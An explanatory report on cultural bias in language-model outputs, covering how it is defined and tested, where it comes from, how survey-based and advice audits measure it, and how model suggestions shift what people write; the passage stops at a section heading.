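# Cultural bias in language-model outputs and its influence on decisions in news, public administration and medicine

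## What cultural bias in a model's output is, and how it reaches a decision

Cultural bias in a language model is a systematic tilt in its outputs toward the norms, sources or assumptions of some cultures when the task gives no reason for it. A fairly harmless example is a chatbot that plans every wedding around a white dress and champagne. The bias matters more when a newsroom asks a model for background on a foreign election, a clinic uses one to draft advice for patients, or a benefits office uses one to summarise applications. Researchers have measured the bias in outputs far more often than its effect on people's decisions, which has to be measured separately.

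### Models, prompts and pipelines

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, the program processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters like. Cultural assumptions can enter through the training texts or the raters.

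The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's question, any attached documents, and the developer's instructions that precede them. A cultural cue is a detail in the prompt, such as a name, language, religion or custom, that suggests a person's cultural background. The model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt contains no such cue.

People seldom use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access. Many systems include retrieval, a step that searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers, so the answer depends on the search results as well as the training. An agent here is a language model that has a role and carries out one or more steps of a task, such as reading a case file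 and drafting a reply. Some definitions are narrower, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for AI that plans and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The broader definition is more useful for tracing bias, because even a model that only summarises a file can change what an official reads.

A pipeline is a chain of automated steps, each using the output of earlier ones. A city office might translate a letter from Somali, search for the rules that apply, summarise the case and rank it by urgency. If the translation loses a detail, the ranking step never receives it.

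### What counts as cultural bias

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured default answers directly. They put ten questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all since superseded. One question asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. They then placed the models' answers on a two-dimensional map of cultural values beside the survey results of 107 countries and territories. With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When the prompt described a person born and living in Jordan, the distance to Jordan fell to 0.36. So the model could approximate the Jordanian average on request, but its default was somewhere else. (The same instruction for Finland backfired, and the distance grew to 2.43.)

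Cultural bias can also be defined by counting a model's choices. *DiSCo* (2026) gives a model several plausible answers to an everyday question, each tied to a different culture, and defines zero bias as choosing each culture equally often. With five cultures, that means a fifth of the time each. This measure is easy to compute, but equal shares are a debatable standard. A person in Lagos who asks what to cook tonight has given the model a reason to choose some cultures' answers more often than others, which is why the definition of cultural bias above includes the condition about the task.

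A model's output can be culturally biased without containing a factual error. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025), people from China, India, Iran and the United States read plots of films from their own countries and wrote down the social norms they found. GPT-4o did the same, and other annotators from each country rated the results. The model's norms were about as accurate as the human ones, scoring the same for India and Iran and 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale for China. But they were more generic, and left out something particular to each culture in a way that a fact-check would not have caught. Conversely, a wrong date for a Chinese festival is an ordinary factual error unless such errors fall mainly on certain cultures.

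Cultural bias is also different from weak performance in a language. AI systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, such as Amharic, but even a fluent answer can be culturally biased. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an earlier study, CAMeL, in which sixteen models favoured Western names, foods and similar items even when the prompt described an Arab setting. Some of those models were trained only on Arabic, so poor Arabic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. To separate the two problems, researchers have to vary the language of the prompt and the country it mentions independently. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) did this and found that models favoured individualist advice even for users from collectivist societies.

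Demographic bias, by race, gender or income, overlaps with cultural bias. The word "Muslim", for example, identifies a group that may face discrimination and also suggests practices such as fasting. Researchers usually test for demographic bias by swapping the group label and checking whether treatment differs. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) cites a study of this type, which covered 1.7 million AI recommendations for emergency patients and found that the advice changed with race, gender or housing status. Testing for cultural bias often also requires an outside standard for what a culture values or does, such as a survey or a clinical guideline.

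Confusing a response to region with a response to poverty can lead to a wrong diagnosis of bias. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two researchers. Three large commercial models favoured researchers from the Global South. This preference was weak or absent when the researchers' countries had equal incomes, so most of the apparent response to region was a response to poverty.

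### Two tests with opposite expectations

The basic way to test whether a model's output responds to culture is to use a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for one cultural or demographic detail. Comparing the outputs shows whether the response changed, but deciding whether it should have changed or stayed the same requires a separate judgement.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted two tests from software engineering. In the first, the invariance test, an edit to the input should leave the output unchanged. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline should not affect whether a program classes the message as a complaint, but when they switched locations like this, one commercial product changed its classification in about a fifth of cases. In the second test, the output should change in a direction the tester specified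 beforehand. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, described a corresponding conflict over systems that write text, where some people expect the systems to behave identically for all social groups and others expect them to adapt.

A medical invariance test adds a cultural detail to an exam question about a patient, such as that the symptoms began during evening prayer at a mosque. The prayer has no bearing on the diagnosis, so any change of answer counts as an error. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri built such variants from 150 exam questions and had a clinician confirm that the correct answer stayed the same in every one. Because any extra sentence might disturb a model, they also made a control set with a neutral line about the patient arriving with a relative and showing identification. Only a change larger than the effect of that line suggests a cultural effect.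 They counted changed answers as well as accuracy, because a model that moves from one wrong diagnosis to another looks stable if the tester tracks only the share of correct answers. The cultural additions lowered accuracy, especially when a patient's identity and a cultural setting appeared together.

In an adaptation test, an answer is wrong if it ignores the person's practices. During Ramadan, for example, observant Muslims abstain from food, drink and oral medicines in daylight. *Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes* (Orabi, Elsherif and colleagues, 2026) explains how to adjust treatment. A patient who takes metformin, a common diabetes tablet, once a day should take the same dose at the sunset meal. One who takes it three times a day should combine the afternoon and evening doses at sunset and take the remaining dose before dawn. A patient who takes premixed insulin twice a day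 should halve the dose before dawn. Telling these patients to take their medicine with breakfast and lunch is bad advice, even if it is sound in general. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* (Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues, 2026) scored chatbots against a guideline of this kind.

The relevant cue in the second case is the patient's fast rather than their religion. Islam exempts many sick people from fasting, but some of them fast anyway. A model that reschedules tablets for every patient with a Muslim name is assuming that they fast because of their apparent religion. If the prompt doesn't make clear whether the patient is fasting, it is better to ask.

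A system can pass one test perfectly and fail the other completely. A system that deletes every cultural detail before the model answers would pass all invariance tests but tell the fasting patient to eat breakfast. A model that adjusts its advice whenever religion comes up might answer every Ramadan question correctly but also change the diagnosis of the man at prayer.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) measures this trade-off for social groups in general, mostly in an American setting. Each of its question sets has 1,000 questions in which a group difference matters and 1,000 in which it does not. Difference awareness is the share of the first thousand that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is A / (A + W), where A is the number of those correct answers and W is the number of questions in the second thousand where the model drew a distinction.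 A model that always draws a distinction, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness.

### Why equal treatment is not enough

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 equate fairness with treating every group the same. That rule is appealing partly because it is easy to check by swapping the group and seeing whether the output changes, but it can lead to wrong answers. In one of their legal questions, a shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads. American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so a model gets the law wrong if it treats a job applicant's hijab like a baseball cap, which the shop may refuse.

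Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had the best results on popular fairness tests, scoring between 0.95 and 1.0, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased made the results worse in nearly every instance. After the instruction, a model's answer would change from correctly stating that women were overrepresented in an occupation to denying any difference.

Researchers still dispute whether models lack the ability to recognise relevant differences between groups, or have it and fail to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the latter in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether a group difference mattered and then answer. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 pairings of model and dataset. On their account, models use equal treatment as a shortcut when they must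 do both steps at once. This does not explain why supplying the right verdict for the first step sometimes failed to improve the final answer, and sometimes made it worse.

There are also good reasons to prefer invariance. The participants in the work of Lucy and colleagues who preferred it worried about false assumptions, and some thought adaptation too hard for these systems to do properly. Their concern is reasonable because a system must identify a person's culture before it can adapt to it. The task must therefore determine which of the two tests to use, and the choice must be made before testing starts. Testers can base it on a clinician's judgment that prayer is irrelevant to a diagnosis, a guideline on how fasting affects a dose, or a statute on the hijab.

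### From output to consequence

A failed test of either kind shows a fault in an output. Several more links lie between that output and any effect on a person, and each needs its own evidence. The table follows an invented case in which a clinic uses a pipeline to write letters to patients with diabetes.

| Link | In the invented case | Evidence the link needs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the skew | Training texts and retrieved documents mostly assume three daytime meals | A comparison of models or searches that differ only in that material |
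| Output | The model recommends metformin with breakfast | Counterfactual pairs, or a comparison with an outside standard |
| Intermediate steps | A summary step drops the patient's remark about Ramadan | The saved output of every step, and a rerun with one step corrected |
| Uptake | A nurse sends the letter unedited | A comparison of what staff write with and without the model's draft, ideally with random assignment |
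| Decision | The clinic sets a breakfast schedule | Records of actual decisions, beside similar cases without the system |
| Consequence | The patient skips tablets or gives up the fast | Follow-up of the patients themselves |

Uptake is the degree to which a person's final text, belief or decision follows the model's output. It has its own row because bias in the output may not reach the decision. A nurse who knows the patient, for example, may correct a badly skewed letter before it harms anyone. High uptake is not a sign of harm if the draft was sound. Tao and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in everyday use, and they leave its effect on real interactions to further research.

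*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) offers indirect evidence about the intermediate steps. The experiment added false hints to medical questions and recorded how often three models switched to the wrong option. With a bare false answer in the prompt, GPT-5.4 chose that option 49% of the time, up from a low starting rate. The shift was 71 points when the hint was attributed to an authority and 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. An early mistake can thus survive a capable model later in the chain. The paper calls this switching "uptake", but no person was involved, and the hints were medical rather than cultural. The experiment shows a route by which cultural bias could travel, but does not measure how much does. Amplification is an increase in measured bias from one step of a pipeline to a later one, so showing it requires a measurement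 at both steps.

### Misdescription and withholding

The resulting harm takes two forms. One is misdescription, in which the output portrays people falsely, crudely or as a stereotype. Lucy and colleagues found automatic reply suggestions that assumed a person's gender or holiday plans. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o avoided stereotypes when it wrote social norms but produced them when it had to predict which norms people from a given country would endorse. Misdescription can do harm even without an official decision, for example by giving a reader a false picture of a community.

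Withholding means that someone receives less of a service or benefit. Lucy and colleagues inserted 226 country names into short messages, and reply suggestions failed to appear for the vast majority of those names, apparently because of filters meant to prevent offence. People who mentioned these countries went without a feature that others had, even though the filters misdescribed nobody.

A reader can find a misdescription in a single text, but withholding usually becomes visible only when someone compares what different people received, and sometimes only when there is not enough for everyone. Before their main experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues gave each model one request at a time, and every model approved every request. An audit that stopped there would have found equal treatment. Preferences appeared once the model could grant only one of two requests. The three large commercial models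 favoured the Global South, while two small open models favoured the Global North. An office that changed its supplier could therefore reverse which region is favoured without changing its instructions to the model.

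## Where the skew comes from and how it is measured

A model can pick up a cultural skew from its training text, from the sample answers and ratings that developers used to refine it, or from the prompt. These causes are hard to separate because they usually vary together. For example, an American model tends to have American developers and mostly English training text, and researchers tend to test it in English. To show that one of these causes the skew, a researcher has to change it and keep the others fixed. Changing a prompt costs almost nothing, but changing the training text is very expensive, so the causal evidence is best for prompts and weakest for training text, even though people cite training text most often as the explanation.

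### Training text

Most of the evidence on training text comes from models whose training data is public, because researchers can search the data for what the model wrote. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this with OLMo-7B, after asking it about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model produced more memorised, culture-specific items for cultures that appear often in its training data, and none for some rare cultures. It also tended to name extremely common items whatever culture the prompt mentioned. These results fit the usual explanation that the skew comes from the training text, but they only show a correlation between word counts and outputs. A causal test would be to retrain the model on a different mix of text.

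*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the moral judgements of a larger model, OLMo-2-32B, in a similar way. Most of the matching phrases came from general web pages, even for test questions of Chinese origin. Non-English answers matched text from the later stages of training more than English answers did. A matching phrase shows where the model could have learned some wording, but not that removing the page from the training data would change the answer.

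More text about a culture does not always reduce the skew. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) extended the CAMeL test to 58,086 Arab and Western names, foods and similar items, each in both Arabic and English. The gap in performance between Arab and Western items was smaller in English than in Arabic, which suggests that the cause is not simply a lack of information about Arab culture. In Arabic, the models performed poorly on items that appear very often in training text, because many of these are also ordinary words (the name Karim also means "generous"). The way models split text into pieces, based on how often strings of letters occur, added to the confusion, especially in models with large Arabic vocabularies. Part of the skew therefore comes from how a model processes a language, and adding Arabic text might not remove it.

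The developer's country is also a poor predictor of which country's views a model's outputs resemble. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the outputs of three models with survey answers from China, Slovakia and the United States. The models differed in which countries they matched, but none came closest to the country most associated with its origin.

### Human feedback and other post-training

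Post-training usually has two stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on sample answers, then use preference training, in which the model learns from answers that people or other models have ranked.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest causal evidence on the first stage. The researchers fine-tuned the same Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models on one of two popular datasets and recorded whether the models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on contested topics such as immigration. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the relevant samples were neutral, while in Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, 67% were supportive. For the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.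 Because the starting model was the same, the sample answers caused the difference, even though people normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions rather than to hold opinions. The experiment shows that post-training can instil a lean, but it covered political stances rather than cultures and doesn't establish how much of the Western lean in commercial models comes from post-training.

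Preference training with two standard datasets then changed the stances very little. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differed mainly in style and length, so the model could learn almost nothing about values from them. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with opposite stances, the common training algorithm DPO shifted the model's stances considerably, but PPO, another common algorithm, still left them almost unchanged.

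Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found the same obstacle with cultural values. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday chatbot requests. The answers reflected different values, and people's preferences varied widely within each country. The 21 models tested on the same requests in English almost always gave secular answers that emphasised individual autonomy, and their range covered the preferences of only 41% of the people. In 60–80% of cases, four answers sampled from one model included none with traditional values, or none that put security first. A grieving person who would prefer religious consolation cannot express that preference by choosing among four secular answers.

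As a remedy, the researchers asked a single model to write sets of four answers that reflected diverse values, and the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Training on these sets taught models preferences that they had failed to learn from ordinary sets. This is causal evidence against the common claim that the skew persists because the raters are Western, since even perfectly representative raters could not have corrected it by ranking answers that all shared the same values.

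Post-training doesn't shift every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, using situations where a personal preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Llama moved furthest towards allowing the preference and Qwen moved slightly in that direction, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) argues that models reflect their creators' values and that post-training is the more likely source, but it offers no causal test. Its scores also overlap between countries. On individualism, in English, the two American models scored 0.15 and 0.35 and the two Chinese models scored 0.04 and 0.19.

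### Synthetic training data

Developers increasingly train models on model-written text, which can pass on the bias of the model that wrote it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on datasets of fixed size and varying the synthetic share from 0 to 50%. For the cultural experiments, Llama wrote the synthetic text itself, for example by answering opinion questions as a person influenced by Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. Since only the synthetic share changed, differences in the results are evidence that it had a causal effect.

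The effects were mixed. On tasks closely related to bias, such as detecting misogyny, performance fell as the share of synthetic data rose. On less related tasks, such as detecting hate speech, a share of 10 or 20% generally improved performance. Stories about Arabic characters contained more negative adjectives when the share reached 20 or 50%, while stories about Spanish characters contained fewer. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the training for five rounds, with synthetic biographies making up half the data each time. The model recommended fewer and fewer Arabic job candidates and more and more Spanish ones.

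Synthetic data does not always hurt the group that is already worse off. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on data that was half synthetic biographies, it recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, the opposite of what Llama's results would suggest. They suspect that earlier post-training had made the model favour underrepresented groups, and that the synthetic data strengthened this tendency.

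### The language of the prompt

To isolate the effect of language, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* told the models which country the user came from and asked for the same advice in English and in the local language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly more collectivist advice in the local language, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved by the same amount in the other direction, and GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. Language therefore has a causal effect, but here it was small and its direction depended on the model. (The translations came from Google Translate, so some of the effect could come from awkward wording.)

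Language may matter more when the prompt contains no other cultural clue. Zhang, Milli and colleagues named no country in their requests, and the models leaned less towards secular and self-expressive answers in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional answers. Indian users may therefore get different default answers depending on whether they write in English or Hindi.

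### Names and presumed culture

A chatbot often has access to the user's name, from a signature, a CV or its memory of earlier conversations. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested what models infer from it. The study put everyday questions about food, clothing and traditions to several models, with and without a line such as "My name is Jun", using 900 popular first names from 30 countries. Only the name differed, so it accounted for any consistent change in the answers.

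Adding a name raised the share of answers that leaned towards the matching culture from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. Japanese and Korean names had some of the strongest effects. Most answers stayed general, so the presumption is only occasional. It was least reliable for names that several cultures share. For Jun, a common name in Japan, China and the Philippines, the answers leaned Japanese 20% of the time, Chinese 10% and Filipino 3%. A man called Jun in Manila is therefore far more likely to get Japanese suggestions than Filipino ones.

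The researchers also asked models directly where each name came from. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the model listed Canada among the possible countries but chose another, often the United States, when it could give only one.

### How the survey map works

The standard way to measure a model's default values is to have it answer questions from the World Values Survey, in which researchers have asked the same questions of representative samples of people in about 120 countries and territories. The version Tao and colleagues used has five steps.

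1. Take ten questions from the survey and its European counterpart. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities, and whether children should learn independence or obedience.
2. Average each country's answers and reduce the ten averages to two numbers with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combinations of answers on which countries differ most. The horizontal axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy and tolerance). The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.
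3. Ask the model the same questions, telling it to answer as "an average human being", and repeat with slightly different descriptions such as "a typical person".
4. Convert the model's answers with the formula used for the countries, so that the model becomes a point on the same map, and average the points.
5. Measure the straight-line distance from the model to each country, d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²), where (x₁, y₁) is the model's point and (x₂, y₂) the country's.

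Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the procedure and placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18). The earlier reference point was (3.35, 0.50). The two points are √(0.31² + 0.32²), or about 0.45, apart, which is small compared with the original distance of 4.10 between GPT-4o and Jordan.

All five OpenAI models that Tao and colleagues tested scored on the self-expression side. They varied much more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-4-turbo was fairly traditional and GPT-3.5-turbo fairly secular. So "Western" in this research mostly means tolerant and individualist, and only sometimes secular. Tao and colleagues named the English prompts, the training text and the values of an American development team as possible causes of the skew, but their method cannot separate the effects of the three.

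### Audits of everyday advice

More recent audits have tested the advice chatbots give, since few people ask them to fill in a values survey. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education and similar matters. Each dilemma had ten possible answers, one for each cultural region defined by GLOBE, a research project on 62 societies. The answers had no regional labels, and their order rotated so that no region gained from its position in the list.

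A model with no preference would choose each region 10% of the time. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, 20.2% of the time on average, ranging from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The Germanic region averaged 12.4%, Sub-Saharan Africa 11.5%, the English-speaking region 11.3%, the Middle East and North Africa 5.8%, and Eastern Europe 5.6%. Models from the same developer resembled each other more than models from the same part of the world did, which again suggests that a developer's methods matter more than its location.

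One weakness is that another model, OpenAI's o3, wrote all ten answers from descriptions of the regions. Human reviewers checked that each answer was reasonable, but o3 may have written the Nordic ones more persuasively, so part of the preference may be for better writing. Using answers written by people from each region would help test this.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write their own advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to leave a degree course that one's parents chose or give up a career because a husband expects it. The models answered users from ten countries, producing 840 answers. Two other models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit then subtracted a score for the user's country, based on World Values Survey answers to a related question.

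On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the country score. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and was 0.82 for India. For Japan it was −0.43, so the advice was more collectivist than the Japanese survey answers. The gap varied about as much by topic as by country. It was 1.85 for the woman's career and about 1.8 for an arranged marriage, but −0.26 for challenging a manager, where the models tended to advise caution.

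These gaps are less exact than they look. Several country scores are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, the two ends of the scale. A national average could reach either end only if every respondent had given the same extreme answer, so the audit appears to have scaled the countries against one another. Japan scored 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so the advice on those could never count as too individualist. On the two marriage dilemmas, the advice could never count as too collectivist for Nigeria, which scored 1.00. The scaling therefore produces some of the contrast between the two countries.

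Scoring the advice itself avoids this problem. When the prompt was in English and named the country, the advice averaged 3.05 for India, 3.50 for Japan and 3.78 for Nigeria, where a higher score means more individualist advice. The American baseline, which named no country, averaged 4.23. The models did adapt to the named country, but badly, since Nigerians received more individualist advice than Japanese users even though the surveys place Nigeria at the collectivist end of the ten countries and Japan at the individualist end.

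### How far the measurements can be trusted

Researchers disagree about whether survey answers measure anything stable in a model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

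The same study found similar instability in a hiring task, where models chose between two versions of a cover letter written in contrasting cultural tones. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. The study also re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model showed this preference when it had to favour one country, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available.

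That result is a good reason to distrust the earlier ranking, but a forced choice can still be informative. Some preferences appear only when a model has to choose, as in the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, and an office that ranks applicants can't answer "no preference" for all of them. The test should use the same response format as the task the model will be used for.

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the survey map with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They found the same Western clustering, and all ten models they could place on the map fell in its self-expressive half. But changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 25 of 29 rewordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable.

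They summarise this instability as a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the variation in a model's answers when it receives the same prompt repeatedly, σ_prompt is the variation when the question is reworded, and σ_culture is the spread of different models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question.

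The signal in this ratio is the difference between models. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the signal would be tiny and the ratio high, even though the whole group really was far from Jordan. The ratio is therefore a strong reason not to rank models by their position on the map or call one "closest to Finland", but a much weaker reason to doubt that they cluster on one side.

Nguyen and Ahmad also question the training-data explanation. If training text determined a model's values, they argue, models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers should score closer to those populations. Three Chinese Qwen2.5 models still scored firmly as self-expressive. AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, refused to answer the question about national pride, so it had no position. With a neutral answer filled in for illustration, it fell near East Asia and Eastern Europe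 and not near any Arab country. They conclude that the Western result reflects training data less than it reflects how researchers have used the survey, with ten questions in English.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model's refusal to answer is not evidence of how training affected its values, and the illustrative position depends on an invented answer. All the prompts were in English, even for the Chinese and Arabic models, which might have brought out the most Western part of what they learned. The Qwen result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a model inherits the values of its developer's country. It is consistent with a version in which most models share a large stock of English web text or learn from other models' answers.

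Evidence for a Western lean now comes from other methods as well as the survey map. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found it in ordinary chatbot requests, Rahman and Salam in choices between answers, and *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* in free-form advice. These methods have different flaws, so the flaws are unlikely to explain all of the agreement. The general direction is well supported for questions about personal and family life, though the exact position of any one model remains uncertain.

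### Default answers that are not Western

Even the direction of the skew changes with the subject. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had a Gemini 3 Flash model complete sentences such as "Time is like ...", with and without a named culture, and measured how similar the metaphors were in meaning. When no culture was named, the metaphors for time and death were closer to the American ones than to those for several other countries. For success they were closer to Japan's than to America's, and for freedom they were closer to Brazil's. For family there was no significant difference. The study tested only one model, with 20 metaphors per condition, but it shows how a single overall score could hide opposite tendencies.

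In the experiment on names, Pawar and colleagues found that when the prompt contained no name, suggestions about food, clothing and traditions drew disproportionately on the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy, so the default answers were not purely Western either. These cultures may have the most recognisable dishes and customs in the training text, which would be a different kind of skew from a preference for individualist advice.

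A model can also misrepresent cultures without favouring any of them. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portrayals of different countries with survey data. The portrayals were very similar to one another and close to the middle of nearly every scale, while the real countries were much further apart. A test that measures only the distance to Western countries would miss this error, because the portrayals are all shifted towards a global average.

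## How skewed suggestions change what people write and choose

The audits above show what models recommend, but not whether people follow their recommendations. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, had six models and 100 Americans complete the same 30 everyday tasks. Three-quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market, while most of the models rarely did. But a shopper with strong views on farmers' markets might ignore an assistant that picks the chain store. To measure how often people follow a suggestion because it was made, researchers also need to know what people do without it.

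### Why people follow suggestions

Autocomplete is the simplest case. A few grey words appear after the cursor, and the writer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. Accepting them saves effort. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as satisficing, or taking the first reasonable option to save time and thought. Writers can also edit what they accept, but they may not edit enough. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes this as anchoring, in which people start from the advice and sometimes fail to move far enough away from it.

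Authority matters more when the output is a score or a recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. A recruiter might overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or reject a good candidate because the system gave a low score. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, contrast automation bias with selective adherence, in which people follow advice mainly when it matches their stereotypes. The difference matters for predicting harm because automation bias would lead people to follow a skew in any direction, while selective adherence would lead them to follow mainly the skews they already share.

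Biased AI advice can also affect the judgements people make later. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants did a task unrelated to culture. They decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with a biased AI also made people's own judgements more biased than before.

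### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how people take up AI writing suggestions. Their participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, and the rest wrote unaided. Everyone wrote short pieces in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers did not tell the model to favour any culture, but its first suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

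In an average task, Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%. The model's text made up 53% of the Indians' final essays and 42% of the Americans'. Indians changed or deleted an accepted suggestion in slightly more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), a sign that the suggestions fitted them less well. Both groups finished faster with help, but each accepted suggestion sped the Indians up less.

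Suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average score for an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Some of this rise was to be expected, because both groups were taking words from the same model. To measure how far each group moved toward the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who had none, and vice versa. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small. Indians also used more of the model's text, which may account for part of the difference.

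The leave-request emails are stronger evidence of a change in style, because they contained no dishes or festivals to reveal the writer's country. A simple classifier could tell Indian emails from American ones with 82.9% accuracy when people wrote unaided, but only 60% when they had suggestions. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%, so with suggestions the classifier could barely distinguish the two groups. Corrected grammar is unlikely to explain this, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian essays. Descriptions also became more generic. Unaided essays about Diwali often included worship rituals, while those written with suggestions emphasised sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

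There is much less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Sushi appeared in three essays by Indians with suggestions and in none by Indians without. The share who wrote about Christmas went from 3 of 24 to 5 of 36, and the share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%. With groups this small, chance could produce all three differences. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity the model suggested. People seem to have resisted suggestions where they already had a preference, such as a favourite actor, but to have been less guarded about phrasing.

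### How a low acceptance rate can fill half a text

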